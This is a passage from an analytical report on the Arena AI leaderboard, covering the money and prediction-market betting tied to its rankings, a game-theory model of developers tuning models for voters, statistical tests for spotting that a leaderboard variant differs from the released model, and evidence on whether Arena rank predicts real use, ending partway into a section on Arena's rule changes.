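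Developers also pay for Arena's private evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this business had annualized revenue of $100 million. The spending shows that developers value voters' reactions, but they could want the feedback to improve their products and care little about the public ranking.

The effect of a high rank on investors and rivals is harder to isolate. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 became the first model to pass 1,500 points on Arena. Within weeks OpenAI declared a "code red", pausing work on advertising and several new features to concentrate on ChatGPT. Invezz (2025) called the timing "no coincidence" and wrote that user engagement had followed Gemini's success on the leaderboard. But OpenAI could tell that Gemini 3 was good without Arena. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* reports that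 Altman called it a great model, and that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, gave up ChatGPT after using Gemini 3 for two hours.

Gemini had also been gaining users well before it passed 1,500 points. Its monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, after Google released the image generator Nano Banana. Google had tested Nano Banana on Arena before its release, according to Web Directions' *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision*, so the site may have brought it some early attention, though the user figures don't measure how much.

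Investors changed their minds about Google's parent company, Alphabet, over roughly the same period. Gulf Times reports that a year earlier they had thought it was badly behind in AI and had driven down its share price. The newspaper also says Gemini 3 "wowed users", and this enthusiasm could have raised the share price whatever Arena's voters thought. A better test would use models whose Arena score appears some days after launch, as the released Maverick's did, and check whether downloads or sales changed on the day of the score.

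### Betting on first place

Some people make or lose money directly on Arena rank. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. At the start of 2025, traders were already betting on which model would top Arena, and Mousterou (2025) noted that Polymarket gave Gemini an 83% chance of leading at the end of January.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists Polymarket's monthly results and trading volumes. The volumes total about $202 million over 15 months.

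| Months | Company in first place at each check | Polymarket volume |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Google | $87.9 million |
| February to September 2026 | Anthropic | $109.7 million |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million |

Volume counts every trade, so these sums are far larger than anyone's winnings. Kalshi, where traders bet on named models instead of companies, handled only about $12 million over the same period. Accrue lists a smaller market on which model would be first on 17 April 2026, and Struct lists another on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter Arena with at least 1,530 points.

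Developers don't receive this money, but they gain publicity, because Polymarket asks which company has the "best AI model" and uses first place on Arena as the answer. Polymarket and Kalshi both use the ranking without style control, so long, heavily formatted answers keep their full advantage in these markets. Private testing also creates a temptation for a developer's staff to bet, since they may know a new model's score before other traders do. DeFi Rate reports no case of anyone trading on this knowledge.

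### What a high rank can cost

Meta's experience with Maverick shows that a high rank can damage a developer's reputation if the public can't use the model that earned it. But according to FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad*, about half the models on the leaderboard had labels such as "experimental" or "preview", and people rarely objected when the released model was good. Meta's release disappointed people, but a developer that tunes a strong model for the leaderboard may lose very little trust.

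Chasing votes can also make the product worse. Surge AI argues that if the whole industry competes for votes that reward "hallucination-plus-formatting", it will build models that produce that. A developer can instead give up votes, as NVIDIA probably did when it rewarded Nemotron 3 Nano for shorter answers.

Chen said some companies care only about real tasks and ignore the marketing value of benchmarks, and he praised Anthropic as especially principled. Anthropic is also a customer of Surge, judging by the title of the Lenny's Podcast episode *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*. The low rank of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 seemed to fit Chen's description. But in 2026 Anthropic won Polymarket's monthly contract eight times in a row, based on rankings not adjusted for style. The results alone don't establish whether Anthropic had begun to tune for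 voters or whether a developer can lead the ranking without doing so.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why two developers might both tune their models even if they would prefer not to. Suppose A and B are equally good at building models, and first place is worth 10 units of profit. Tuning costs 2 units in extra work and a worse product. If both tune or neither does, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one tunes, it comes first 90% of the time.

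| | B doesn't tune | B tunes |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't tune** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **A tunes** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B doesn't tune its model, A can raise its expected profit from 5 to 7 by tuning. If B does tune, A can raise it from 1 to 3. A therefore gains by tuning whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 3, although they could have had 5 each if neither had tuned. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

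With V as the value of first place, p as the lone tuner's chance of winning it and c as the cost of tuning, the result depends on one assumption:

(p − ½) × V > c

For tuning to be worthwhile, the extra chance of coming first must be worth more than tuning costs. In the example, the extra chance is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, and tuning costs 2.

Whether this holds depends partly on how close the contest is. Suppose tuning adds 20 Arena points, and the gap between the two developers' models without tuning varies from release to release, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points. If only one developer tunes, it will come first about 91% of the time. With a standard deviation of 100 points, it will come first only 58% of the time, and tuning will add 0.8 units of expected profit for a cost of 2. The top ten models in November 2026 were within 26 points of one another, so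 small gains from tuning were probably worth more than they would be in a contest with a clear leader.

The risk of exposure can make tuning a bad choice. In the original example, tuning leaves a developer 2 units better off. If exposure would mean losing 10 units through lost trust, tuning leaves the developer worse off on average once the chance of exposure is above 20%. A promise between A and B not to tune would also help both, but neither could easily check that the other was keeping it, because Arena shows a variant's private scores only to its developer. A model can also pick up a winning style from ordinary preference training, even if its developer keeps the promise.

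Arena disputes that developers lose anything by tuning. According to The Decoder, it replied to the audit that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". If customers share the voters' tastes, each developer might gain 1 unit by tuning instead of losing 2. Both would then get 6 by tuning, more than the 5 they would get otherwise, and there would be no dilemma. That could well be true of a chatbot for casual conversation, but it is much less likely for a model that fills in insurance forms.

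## How to tell that a model was tuned for a leaderboard

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's training records, but they can compare the name and answers of the model on the leaderboard with those of the public release. Differences can show that the public gets another model. Outsiders can also compare a model's ranks under different judges, but this is weaker evidence because it shows only that the model suits some judges better than others.

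### Checking the names

The quickest check is to compare the model's name on the leaderboard, in the launch announcement and on the download page. Arena listed Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, but Meta released Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, which Tech Edition names as the lower-ranked version. Charts and footnotes can also reveal tuning. Meta's phrase "optimized for conversationality" appeared in a chart on the official Llama website, according to ATL FM News. *The Llama 4 Herd* advises anyone citing an outside leaderboard to verify that the tested system is exactly the released one.

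This kind of mismatch is the strongest evidence, because the developer has put the difference in writing. But it is easy to miss, as Willison found, and a developer could also give two models the same name.

Names can also differ for harmless reasons. Arena's changelog for October 2026 includes "Claude Haiku 5.5 (High)", where "High" is the effort setting, and a Nemotron model marked "(NVFP4)", which is the number format it runs in. Neither label means the model was trained separately, although a customer who runs Haiku at a lower setting shouldn't expect the same score.

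### Sending both models the same prompts

If the names don't settle the matter, an investigator can give both models the same prompts and compare the length, emojis, formatting and tone of their answers. An outsider usually can't send prompts to an unreleased variant, but may find its answers in published battles. LMArena published more than 2,000 battles with the experimental Maverick, so anyone with enough computing power could have run the released model on the same prompts and compared the answers.

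The number of prompts needed depends on how much the lengths vary. Suppose the leaderboard version averages 600 tokens per answer, with a standard deviation of 400, and the public version averages 500, with a standard deviation of 300. Both will write more on some prompts than on others, so assume a correlation of 0.5 between their lengths. The variance of the difference on a single prompt is then:

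s² = 400² + 300² − 2 × 0.5 × 400 × 300 = 130,000

For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d tokens, the number of prompts is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² = 7.84 × 130,000 / 100² ≈ 102

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 the chance of detection. If the two models answered different prompts, the last term in s² would disappear and each model would need about twice as many prompts.

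| Difference in average length | Prompts, if both models answer the same ones | Prompts per model, if they answer different ones |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 26 | 49 |
| 100 tokens | 102 | 196 |
| 50 tokens | 408 | 784 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts. Checking more traits also takes more prompts, because each check adds a chance of a false alarm. Four independent checks at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 19% of the time. Lowering the threshold for each check to 1.25% brings that back to about 5%, but raises the number of prompts from 102 to about 145.

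A classifier can also detect differences that nobody thought to count. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to recognise which model had written each answer. The classifier was very accurate and formatting contributed only moderately, so two models can be easy to tell apart even when their answers have similar layouts.

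The most common false alarm is probably a difference in settings. A system prompt that asks for friendly answers, or a different length limit, can make the same model seem like two different models. Investigators should therefore try the public model with several plausible system prompts and settings, much as testers tried Meta's recommended prompt with Maverick.

The public copy may itself be a different model from the one advertised. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested companies that resell access to well-known models. One advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. An investigator who used such a reseller could blame OpenAI for the reseller's deception. For an open-weight model, investigators can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

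### Testing whether two services run the same model

Statistical tests can detect differences between models that counting emojis would miss. Researchers designed most of these tests to catch hosting companies that serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise, but a leaderboard variant poses much the same problem.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both services. They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. Then they calculate:

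distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from A match at 12% of positions on average, two from B at 14%, and one from each at 9%. The distance is 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.08. If A and B were the same model, the distance should be close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the two services many times and recalculating the distance each time shows how large a distance chance alone could produce.

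With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm level in hard cases, where the service ran the right model at lower numerical precision or added a hidden statistical watermark to its text. It caught all complete swaps except some between closely related models, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which it told apart 75% of the time. More than half the time, it also detected a Llama model that had received only 42 steps of extra training. That result is the most relevant to leaderboards, where variants often differ only in their final training.

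In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services, for no more than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published Llama weights.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service, but also needs the genuine model's weights. The researchers use the genuine model to generate 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. For each prompt, they rank the suspect answer against those 100 by how predictable its words are to the genuine model. If the models are identical, every rank is equally likely, so the models probably differ when the suspect answers cluster near one end of the ranking.

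Zhu and colleagues also checked for false alarms by running identical models on two kinds of graphics chip. Their own test flagged a difference 6% to 9% of the time, and their version of Gao and colleagues' test did so 8% to 14% of the time, although both were set for a 5% false-alarm rate. In another comparison, Gao and colleagues' test flagged a hosted Mistral model every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%.

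Tests from 2026 reduce the cost or the false alarms. *One Token Is Enough* (Brückner, 2026) identifies a model from the distribution of its one-token replies to simple tasks in four languages. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a service to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, 50 times for each of five prompts. Models pick some options more often than others, so the researchers compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the genuine model. An audit costs less than five cents.

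*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for legitimate differences in settings. It measures how improbable each answer is under the genuine model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still unusual. It sets the threshold by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

| Test | Answers from the suspect service | False alarms | Detection |
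|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | 5%, by design | 77.4%, for altered copies of the right model |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 6% to 9% | Detects extra training after one pass through 500 examples |
| Brückner | About 120 | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | 5%, by design | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for four models studied closely |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | At most 6.9% on 26 honest services | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases where a substitute wrote 10% of answers |

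The detection rates aren't directly comparable because the tests involved different tasks. A substitute model that writes one answer in ten is much harder to detect than one that writes them all. When TokenRhythm adapted the tests of Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither test detected the 10% substitution at all.

Differences in settings remain a serious problem for the cheap tests. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but told it to answer directly, write in lower case, choose evenly among the options or reply in the JSON data format. Their test then flagged DeepSeek's model as different at least 99% of the time. Even the mildest changes, such as a neutral system prompt, sometimes triggered a false alarm. Their 5% false-alarm rate therefore applies only when both services use the same settings, and outsiders rarely know a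 model's settings on Arena.

Getting enough answers from Arena is also slow, because the site chooses which models a visitor gets. In early 2025, no Meta model appeared in more than 17.9% of a day's battles, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Even at that rate, collecting 250 replies with one prompt per battle would take about 1,400 battles. Zhu and colleagues' test suits published battles better, because they usually provide one answer to each prompt. TokenRhythm's test could use them too, but tuning a variant for style changes every answer, and the test may attribute part of that change to a harmless difference in settings.

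These tests can also catch a developer that answers requests from Arena with a special version of its model under the ordinary name, which a check of names would miss. A developer that hosts its own model may be able to tell which requests come from Arena. There is no public evidence that any developer has swapped models in this way.

### Asking a code-named model who made it

Private variants have no public version to compare them with. To find out who had made them, Singh and colleagues wrote a script for *The Leaderboard Illusion* that started battles on Arena and asked both models "Who are you?", sometimes adding "Respond with only your name and who trained you." It then asked a question that both should answer identically, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. After each vote, the script recorded the models' code names and replies. Singh and colleagues attributed a variant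 to a developer if its replies consistently named that developer. The 5,864 battles should not have affected the rankings, because Arena discards votes from battles in which models identify themselves.

Some identifications rest on much more evidence than others. The variant kronus named Meta in 73 replies, but the seven variants called unicorn-engine did so in only 18 replies combined, and two of them in just one each. Without those seven, Meta's count of variants would fall from 27 to 20, still twice Google's. Amazon's raspberry refused to identify itself in most replies and named Amazon in only three.

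Models sometimes name the wrong maker. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a model called Spark that identified itself as ChatGPT. A model can learn such a claim from another model's answers in its training data, or make it up. In the audit, five of Arena's own routers, which pass each prompt to another company's model, gave their maker as OpenAI or Google. Singh and colleagues corrected this using the routers' names.

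These errors probably did not inflate Meta's count much. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts to confuse models about their identity, found that models claiming the wrong developer mostly named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. More likely, another company further trained a Llama model without changing its original self-description, and the model was wrongly counted as Meta's. Similar code names and release dates make that implausible for most of the 27, but it could explain one or two.

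Technical clues may be no more reliable than asking. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a method for recognising related models from the number of tokens each service counts in a prompt. The method was perfect on the cases used to develop it. On new cases, it could make a strict comparison only half the time, and in those comparisons it recognised only half of the related pairs.

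### Comparing ranks

A quick check is to compare a model's rank on Arena's site with and without style control. A large fall when style control is applied, like Grok-2 mini's in 2024, suggests that the model's votes depended on length and formatting. Changes in score are more informative than changes in rank, because a model in a crowded part of the list can lose several places over a few points. Style control can wrongly penalize a model whose long answers are useful, and it can miss one that wins votes with an appealing tone.

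An investigator can also look for a model that does much better with one kind of judge than another, as Nemotron 70B did with automatic judges. The gap may come from different prompts, competitors or dates instead of different tastes, so the comparison should include only models that appear on both lists. A fairer test would be to have an automatic judge compare pairs of answers that people had already voted on. If it chose one model's answers much more often than the voters did, the prompts and opponents could not explain the gap.

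These two comparisons can't reveal that a developer submitted a special version, and they can make a model look suspicious when its developer simply trained it to be pleasant to talk to.

### Why a difference doesn't prove intent

Once an investigator has ruled out settings, hosting errors and chance, a difference in answers shows that the two models are different, but not why. The same 100-token gap could arise because the developer tuned one model for voters, submitted an early version and kept training, or made the released model more concise because customers complained.

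Ordinary preference training can make a model's answers longer and add more praise, so these traits don't prove that the developer tuned it for a leaderboard. To establish intent, an investigator needs evidence from inside the company, such as an instruction to raise the Arena score, a record of choosing among variants by that score, or an admission.

A developer can also avoid a mismatch by releasing the tuned model. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick, the names and answers would have matched, and a same-model test would have flagged it only by accident, even though the model would have been just as wordy and its votes just as dependent on style. Nemotron 70B would pass a mismatch test because NVIDIA released the model it had advertised. To find tuning in such a model, an investigator would need the developer's records or an earlier version, to check whether its style changed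 while its accuracy stayed the same.

### What each method would have shown for Maverick

Comparing the name on the leaderboard with the one on the download page would have exposed the mismatch on launch day.

Comparing answers would have taken a few dozen prompts at most, if the variant's replies were as long as readers described. Using all 2,000 published battles, and assuming the same spreads as in the example above, the comparison could have detected a length difference as small as 23 tokens. It would also have shown what the difference was, which the names could not.

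Zhu and colleagues' test would almost certainly have flagged the variant from the published battles and the released weights. Their paper came out two months after the launch, but Gao and colleagues' paper was already available. Asking each Maverick which company made it would have been useless, because both would presumably have answered Meta.

According to The Decoder, style control lowered the variant only from second place to fifth, a drop that would not have raised much suspicion by itself. Nobody else could test the variant, so nobody could compare its rank across leaderboards.

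None of these methods would have shown that Meta had tuned the variant to do well on Arena. The best evidence for that is still Zuckerberg's admission, which Willison quoted.

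## How well Arena rank predicts real use

A model tuned for voters misleads a buyer only if the buyer expects its rank to predict something besides votes. A high rank could mean that people will prefer one of the model's answers to a rival's, keep using the model for months, pay for it or build software on it, or get their work right with its help. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a programmer might prefer a long, friendly answer, find a bug in its code an hour later, and go back to another model by the end of the month.

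### Predicting a single vote

Arena's overall rank averages votes across everything its visitors ask. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) tested how well that average predicts individual votes, using 41,507 battles kept out of training, which involved 34 models. The overall leaderboard predicted votes better than assigning every result the same chance. A system that estimated a separate ranking for each prompt improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard had improved on equal chances.

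A model's lead over another can vary widely with the type of prompt. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open Meta model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. A company that recommends films would learn little from the overall gap between the two models.

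### Why a winning answer can wear thin

The first 243,329 Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single prompt. A 450-word answer might beat an equally correct 150-word answer because it looks more thorough. At 240 words a minute, the longer answer takes an extra 75 seconds to read, which a voter can avoid by skimming. Someone who has to read 20 such answers a day at work loses 25 minutes.

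Praise may also become less effective with repetition. In a single battle, "That's a very insightful question!" can pass for a reaction to the question, but a user who gets the same line all week knows it isn't. Mistakes tend to surface after the vote, when the code fails or the advice turns out badly.

This is plausible, but no published study appears to have followed users of a chatty model for weeks to see whether they tired of it.

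### Who keeps using a model

The nearest evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. It grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model, then counted how many were active in later months. About 40% of users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. No group of Llama 4 Maverick users showed similar retention.

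Arena rank matched user retention in two of these cases, since Gemini 2.5 Pro led the leaderboard in April 2025 and the released Maverick ranked 32nd. Meta never released the tuned Maverick, so the data can't show whether it would have kept its users. GPT-4o mini, which shared sixth place in August 2024, is harder to classify because it kept many of the users who arrived at its July 2024 launch, but later arrivals soon left. Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't retain any group of users well, yet it was the second most used model on OpenRouter in April 2025, so heavy use doesn't imply that users stay.

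All five authors work for OpenRouter, which earns a fee on the traffic, or for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen Horowitz also sponsored Arena's founding paper, so it has ties to both Arena and OpenRouter.

People may also leave a model they still like because a better one has come out. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. For 28 leading models still on sale a year later, the paper estimated that newer models from rivals took 84% of the lost share of traffic and newer models from the same developer took 14%.

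Only about 1% of the loss came from a decline in the model's own appeal, which is where fatigue would show up. That estimate is fragile, with a 95% range from −36% to 22%, and it rose to 48% when the researchers used models at least a year old as their fixed point of comparison. Leading models took about seven months to lose half their share in role-play, where tone matters a great deal, and nine weeks in programming. These results give no sign that users tire of a style quickly, but much of OpenRouter's traffic comes from software, which doesn't get tired.

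### Developers chose Claude while voters ranked it 20th

The clearest gap between Arena rank and developers' choices involves Anthropic's Claude models. On 30 April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th on Arena, although Willison preferred it for everyday work. It was the most used model on OpenRouter that month, with 1.21 trillion tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arena's leader at the start of April, was eighth with 228 billion, though its preview version had only just appeared on OpenRouter.

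The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed OpenRouter's rankings as an alternative to Arena's. He argued that OpenRouter's customers have real tasks and private tests, and that by choosing a model they vote for a combination of capability and cost. Willison liked the idea but noted that one very large customer could move the rankings by switching models. In an interview that Willison quoted, Zuckerberg said Meta would judge its models mainly by how people used its products.

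Claude's share of spending was even larger than its share of tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Claude received more than 60% of programming spending on OpenRouter for most of the period from May to November 2025, against about 15% for Google. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone took more than 80% of all revenue on the site early that year.

Arena's voters can be right about their own prompts and still favor different models from OpenRouter's users, because the two groups use models for different work. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half late in the year, while only about a quarter of Arena's newer prompts involved coding. Caoui estimated voters' preferences from 85,257 battles and found that higher scores on coding benchmarks helped a model on coding and mathematics prompts, but were associated with fewer votes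 on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and finding information. A model built for programmers could therefore rank low overall and still be their best choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably also lost votes because of its plain style, since it rose in the ranking when Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, formatting and tone.

Requests on OpenRouter are also much longer than Arena prompts, which averaged 95 tokens in Arena's first nine months. The average OpenRouter request contained about 1,500 input tokens in early 2024 and more than 6,000 by late 2025, because developers send code, documents and earlier conversation along with the question.

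By 11 February 2026 the mismatch at the top of the list had disappeared. Cherry AI's *Model Rankings*, an automated copy of Arena's table, had two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in first and second place, with 1,505 and 1,503 points. Developers had already been spending heavily on Claude for at least a year, so someone choosing a coding model in early 2025 would have done better to look at what other programmers paid for than at Arena rank. But the two leaders were newer models, and their rise doesn't show that voters had come to like the qualities developers valued in the older ones.

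### What OpenRouter's figures leave out

OpenRouter warns on its rankings page that token counts don't measure users or spending, and that some models use more tokens than others for the same work. A wordy model therefore gets some advantage in these rankings, but much less than on Arena. The average request in late 2025 had more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, so a model that doubled the length of its answers would add only about 6% to its total.

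Aubakirova and colleagues call the traffic representative. Zhang and colleagues are rightly more cautious. They describe OpenRouter's customers as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and point out that large companies with negotiated contracts are missing. People who use the developers' own apps, such as ChatGPT, are also missing. They probably resemble Arena's voters more than programmers do, so Arena might predict their choices better.

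Some continued use is also habit. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. Most of the others sent over 90% of their traffic to one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of OpenRouter applications used two or more models in the latest month of its data. But habit can't be very strong if a leading model loses half its share within twelve weeks.

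Demirer and colleagues also found that no model led in every use. Programmers bought models close to the best available, while people used much less capable ones for role-play and translation. One of the four authors has a post at Amazon, which has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and two work for Microsoft, whose Azure service sells OpenAI's models. The findings don't obviously favour any of these companies.

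*The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, all of whom distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as rough guides. Their colleagues' advice mattered more when they picked a model. Eight researchers can't represent developers in general, but their answers suggest that a model could become popular with programmers through recommendations, even without a high rank. Votes cast inside a code editor would test the models more directly, because programmers can run the code before choosing.

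### Do better scores bring more traffic?

In November 2026, The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* compared 26 models' traffic on OpenRouter over 30 days with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The site, which publishes machine-run regressions, had planned to use Arena scores but had no convenient way to download them, so the result does not show how well Arena rank predicts use.

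There was no detectable relationship between models' index scores and their traffic. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 58.4, but ranked fifth in traffic with 26.9 trillion tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 27.8 and handled 55.1 trillion, more than any other model in the sample. The estimated effect of ten extra index points was a 14% fall in traffic, but the 95% range ran from a 50% fall to a 49% rise.

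Adjusting for price changed the estimate to a 25% rise, with an even wider range, from a 54% fall to more than three times the traffic. The sample is too small to rule out a large effect of quality. The regression also left out ten of the 36 models with scores because they never reached OpenRouter's daily top 50. A weak model gets into the top 50 only if something else attracts customers, such as a low price or a free offer, so leaving out the unpopular weak models makes weakness appear to reduce traffic less than it does.

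Another weak point is Kimi K3, which had the lowest score, 17.4, but ranked tenth in traffic. The score is labeled "Low", which probably refers to a low-effort setting. If the traffic figure covers every setting, the regression paired the model's total traffic with its worst score.

Zhang and colleagues analyzed 11,004 weekly observations of 261 model versions and reached a very different result. They compared versions from the same developer, adjusting for price, speed and other features. A version one standard deviation more capable, as measured by benchmarks, had about 15 times the traffic share. The effect was strongest in programming, at about 21 times, and too small to distinguish from zero in trivia. Part of it could reflect qualities that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, but several checks changed the estimate only modestly. This is better evidence than the 26-model regression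 because it covers far more models and compares more similar ones.

No published study appears to have run the same analysis with Arena scores. Caoui supplies one half of a possible link. Other things equal, a model that scored ten points higher on a 100-point benchmark index would win about 58% of the votes that named a winner. So benchmark scores go with votes, and they also go with use. It is tempting to conclude that votes go with use, but two positive correlations don't guarantee a third. If r₁ is the correlation between votes and benchmarks and r₂ the correlation between benchmarks and use, the correlation between votes and use can be as low as:

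r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If both correlations are 0.7, the formula gives 0.49 − 0.51, or about zero. The link does not hold if the part of a vote that benchmarks don't explain, such as a taste for long answers, is unrelated to what people later use. Arena publishes its scores and OpenRouter its traffic, so someone could estimate the correlation directly. They would have to adjust for price, exclude models that customers couldn't yet buy, and include unpopular models.

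### Where voters and experts agree

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model performs in long, consequential tasks. The point about long tasks is fair, since Arena battles rarely involve them. The claim about persuasiveness is too strong, because voters agreed 73% to 83% of the time with the experts who checked the facts for Chiang and colleagues, though Surge AI's audit was much harsher.

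The experts' verdicts also show how voters' mistakes affect the scores. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against two weaker models, in samples of 160 battles.

| Opponent | Voters | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Voters picked the same winner as the experts but by a smaller margin. On Arena's scale, they put GPT-4 Turbo about 254 points ahead of Llama 2 13B, and the experts put it 329 to 370 ahead. Random mistakes would have this effect. If the true win rate is 88% and voters pick the wrong answer in 9% of battles, whichever model wrote it, the measured rate is:

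0.88 × 0.91 + 0.12 × 0.09 ≈ 81%

Random voting mistakes pull every result towards 50% but leave the models in the right order. Tuning a model to voters' tastes causes mistakes that all favour that model. Suppose two models should each win half of their battles against each other, but voters wrongly choose the tuned one in 9% of the battles it should lose. It then wins 54.5%, a lead of about 31 rating points.

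The check was limited to an easy case, because GPT-4 Turbo was far better than both opponents. The researchers also ran Arena, and they recruited the experts from graduate students at Berkeley, where most of the researchers worked. However, the experts didn't know which model had written which answer.

Arena's category rankings avoid some of the problems with its overall list. A ranking based only on coding prompts is closer to a programmer's needs, and programmers have good reason to prefer it because results differ so much between topics. But voters still mostly judge one answer at a time, and each category has wider margins of error because it has fewer votes than the whole site. Newer task-based rankings are meant to be closer to real work.

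### How far to trust a lead

Arena rank is a strong guide to which model visitors will prefer over many prompts, but a weak guide to any single vote. When the gap is about 200 points, as in the experts' check, it is also a reasonable guide to which model gives more correct answers. We have no comparable evidence for a gap of 20 points, which style alone can produce.

Arena rank predicted developers' paid use poorly in 2025, when the main mismatch was Claude, the largest seller. It seems to have predicted paid use better since early 2026. The known cases of continued use mostly agree with the rank, but there are too few to give it much weight. A buyer who needs a model for daily work would learn more from the ranking for the relevant category, followed by a few weeks' trial on the company's own tasks.

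## Arena's rules, revenue and independence

Since Meta entered an experimental version of Maverick, Arena has tightened its rules on which models it lists and how it labels new scores. It still lets developers test private variants without a fixed limit and keep the results secret. It has also become a business that sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. No published evidence shows that paying customers rank higher. But Arena probably earns more when they run more tests, so it now has a commercial reason not to limit private testing.

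### How the rules changed

LMArena dates its policy on unreleased models to 1 March 2024. It is hard to check how clearly the first version allowed several variants of a model, because the page at the policy's old address, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now includes rules from 2025.

On 27 May, Arena published the revised rules it had promised after the Maverick launch (LMArena, 2025). They explicitly allowed all developers to test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Meta's 27 variants would have triggered the label, but Google's ten would have been one too few.

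In September 2025 Arena switched to a "preliminary" label for any model that a developer had tested anonymously before release, according to Arena's changelog. The new rule covers more models but is vaguer, because it requires "enough" fresh votes without giving a number. Arena does not say in either rule that it discards the private votes when it removes the label. If it keeps them, a model with 3,000 private votes and 2,000 fresh ones keeps 60% of any lucky gain from the private test.

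Arena also made style control the default view of its text leaderboard, apparently in May 2025. The changelog starts in July and doesn't record the switch, but an entry for 26 August implies that the adjustment was already standard. Arena had found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so it went back to ranking its search leaderboard without style control while it studied the difference. For a developer that wins votes through length and bold type, the new default probably mattered more than the labels, because it changes the model's rank rather than just the note beside it.

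Arena's most direct response to the Maverick case is in the version of its policy dated 30 April 2026. Arena can now list a model at launch, before its general release, if visitors can already chat with it on the site. The developer must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the score until voters have tested the released version. Under these rules, Meta would have had to sign a false statement to get the experimental Maverick listed this way. But the policy doesn't specify how Arena checks that the two models match, and removing a score is a mild penalty if the press has already covered the launch.

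The April 2026 version of Arena's policy also let developers choose a system prompt for a public model. Developers could therefore tune a model's style to voters without any training, for example with a prompt that asks for long, friendly answers. The current policy no longer mentions system prompts, but it doesn't forbid them.

### What happened to the audit's five recommendations

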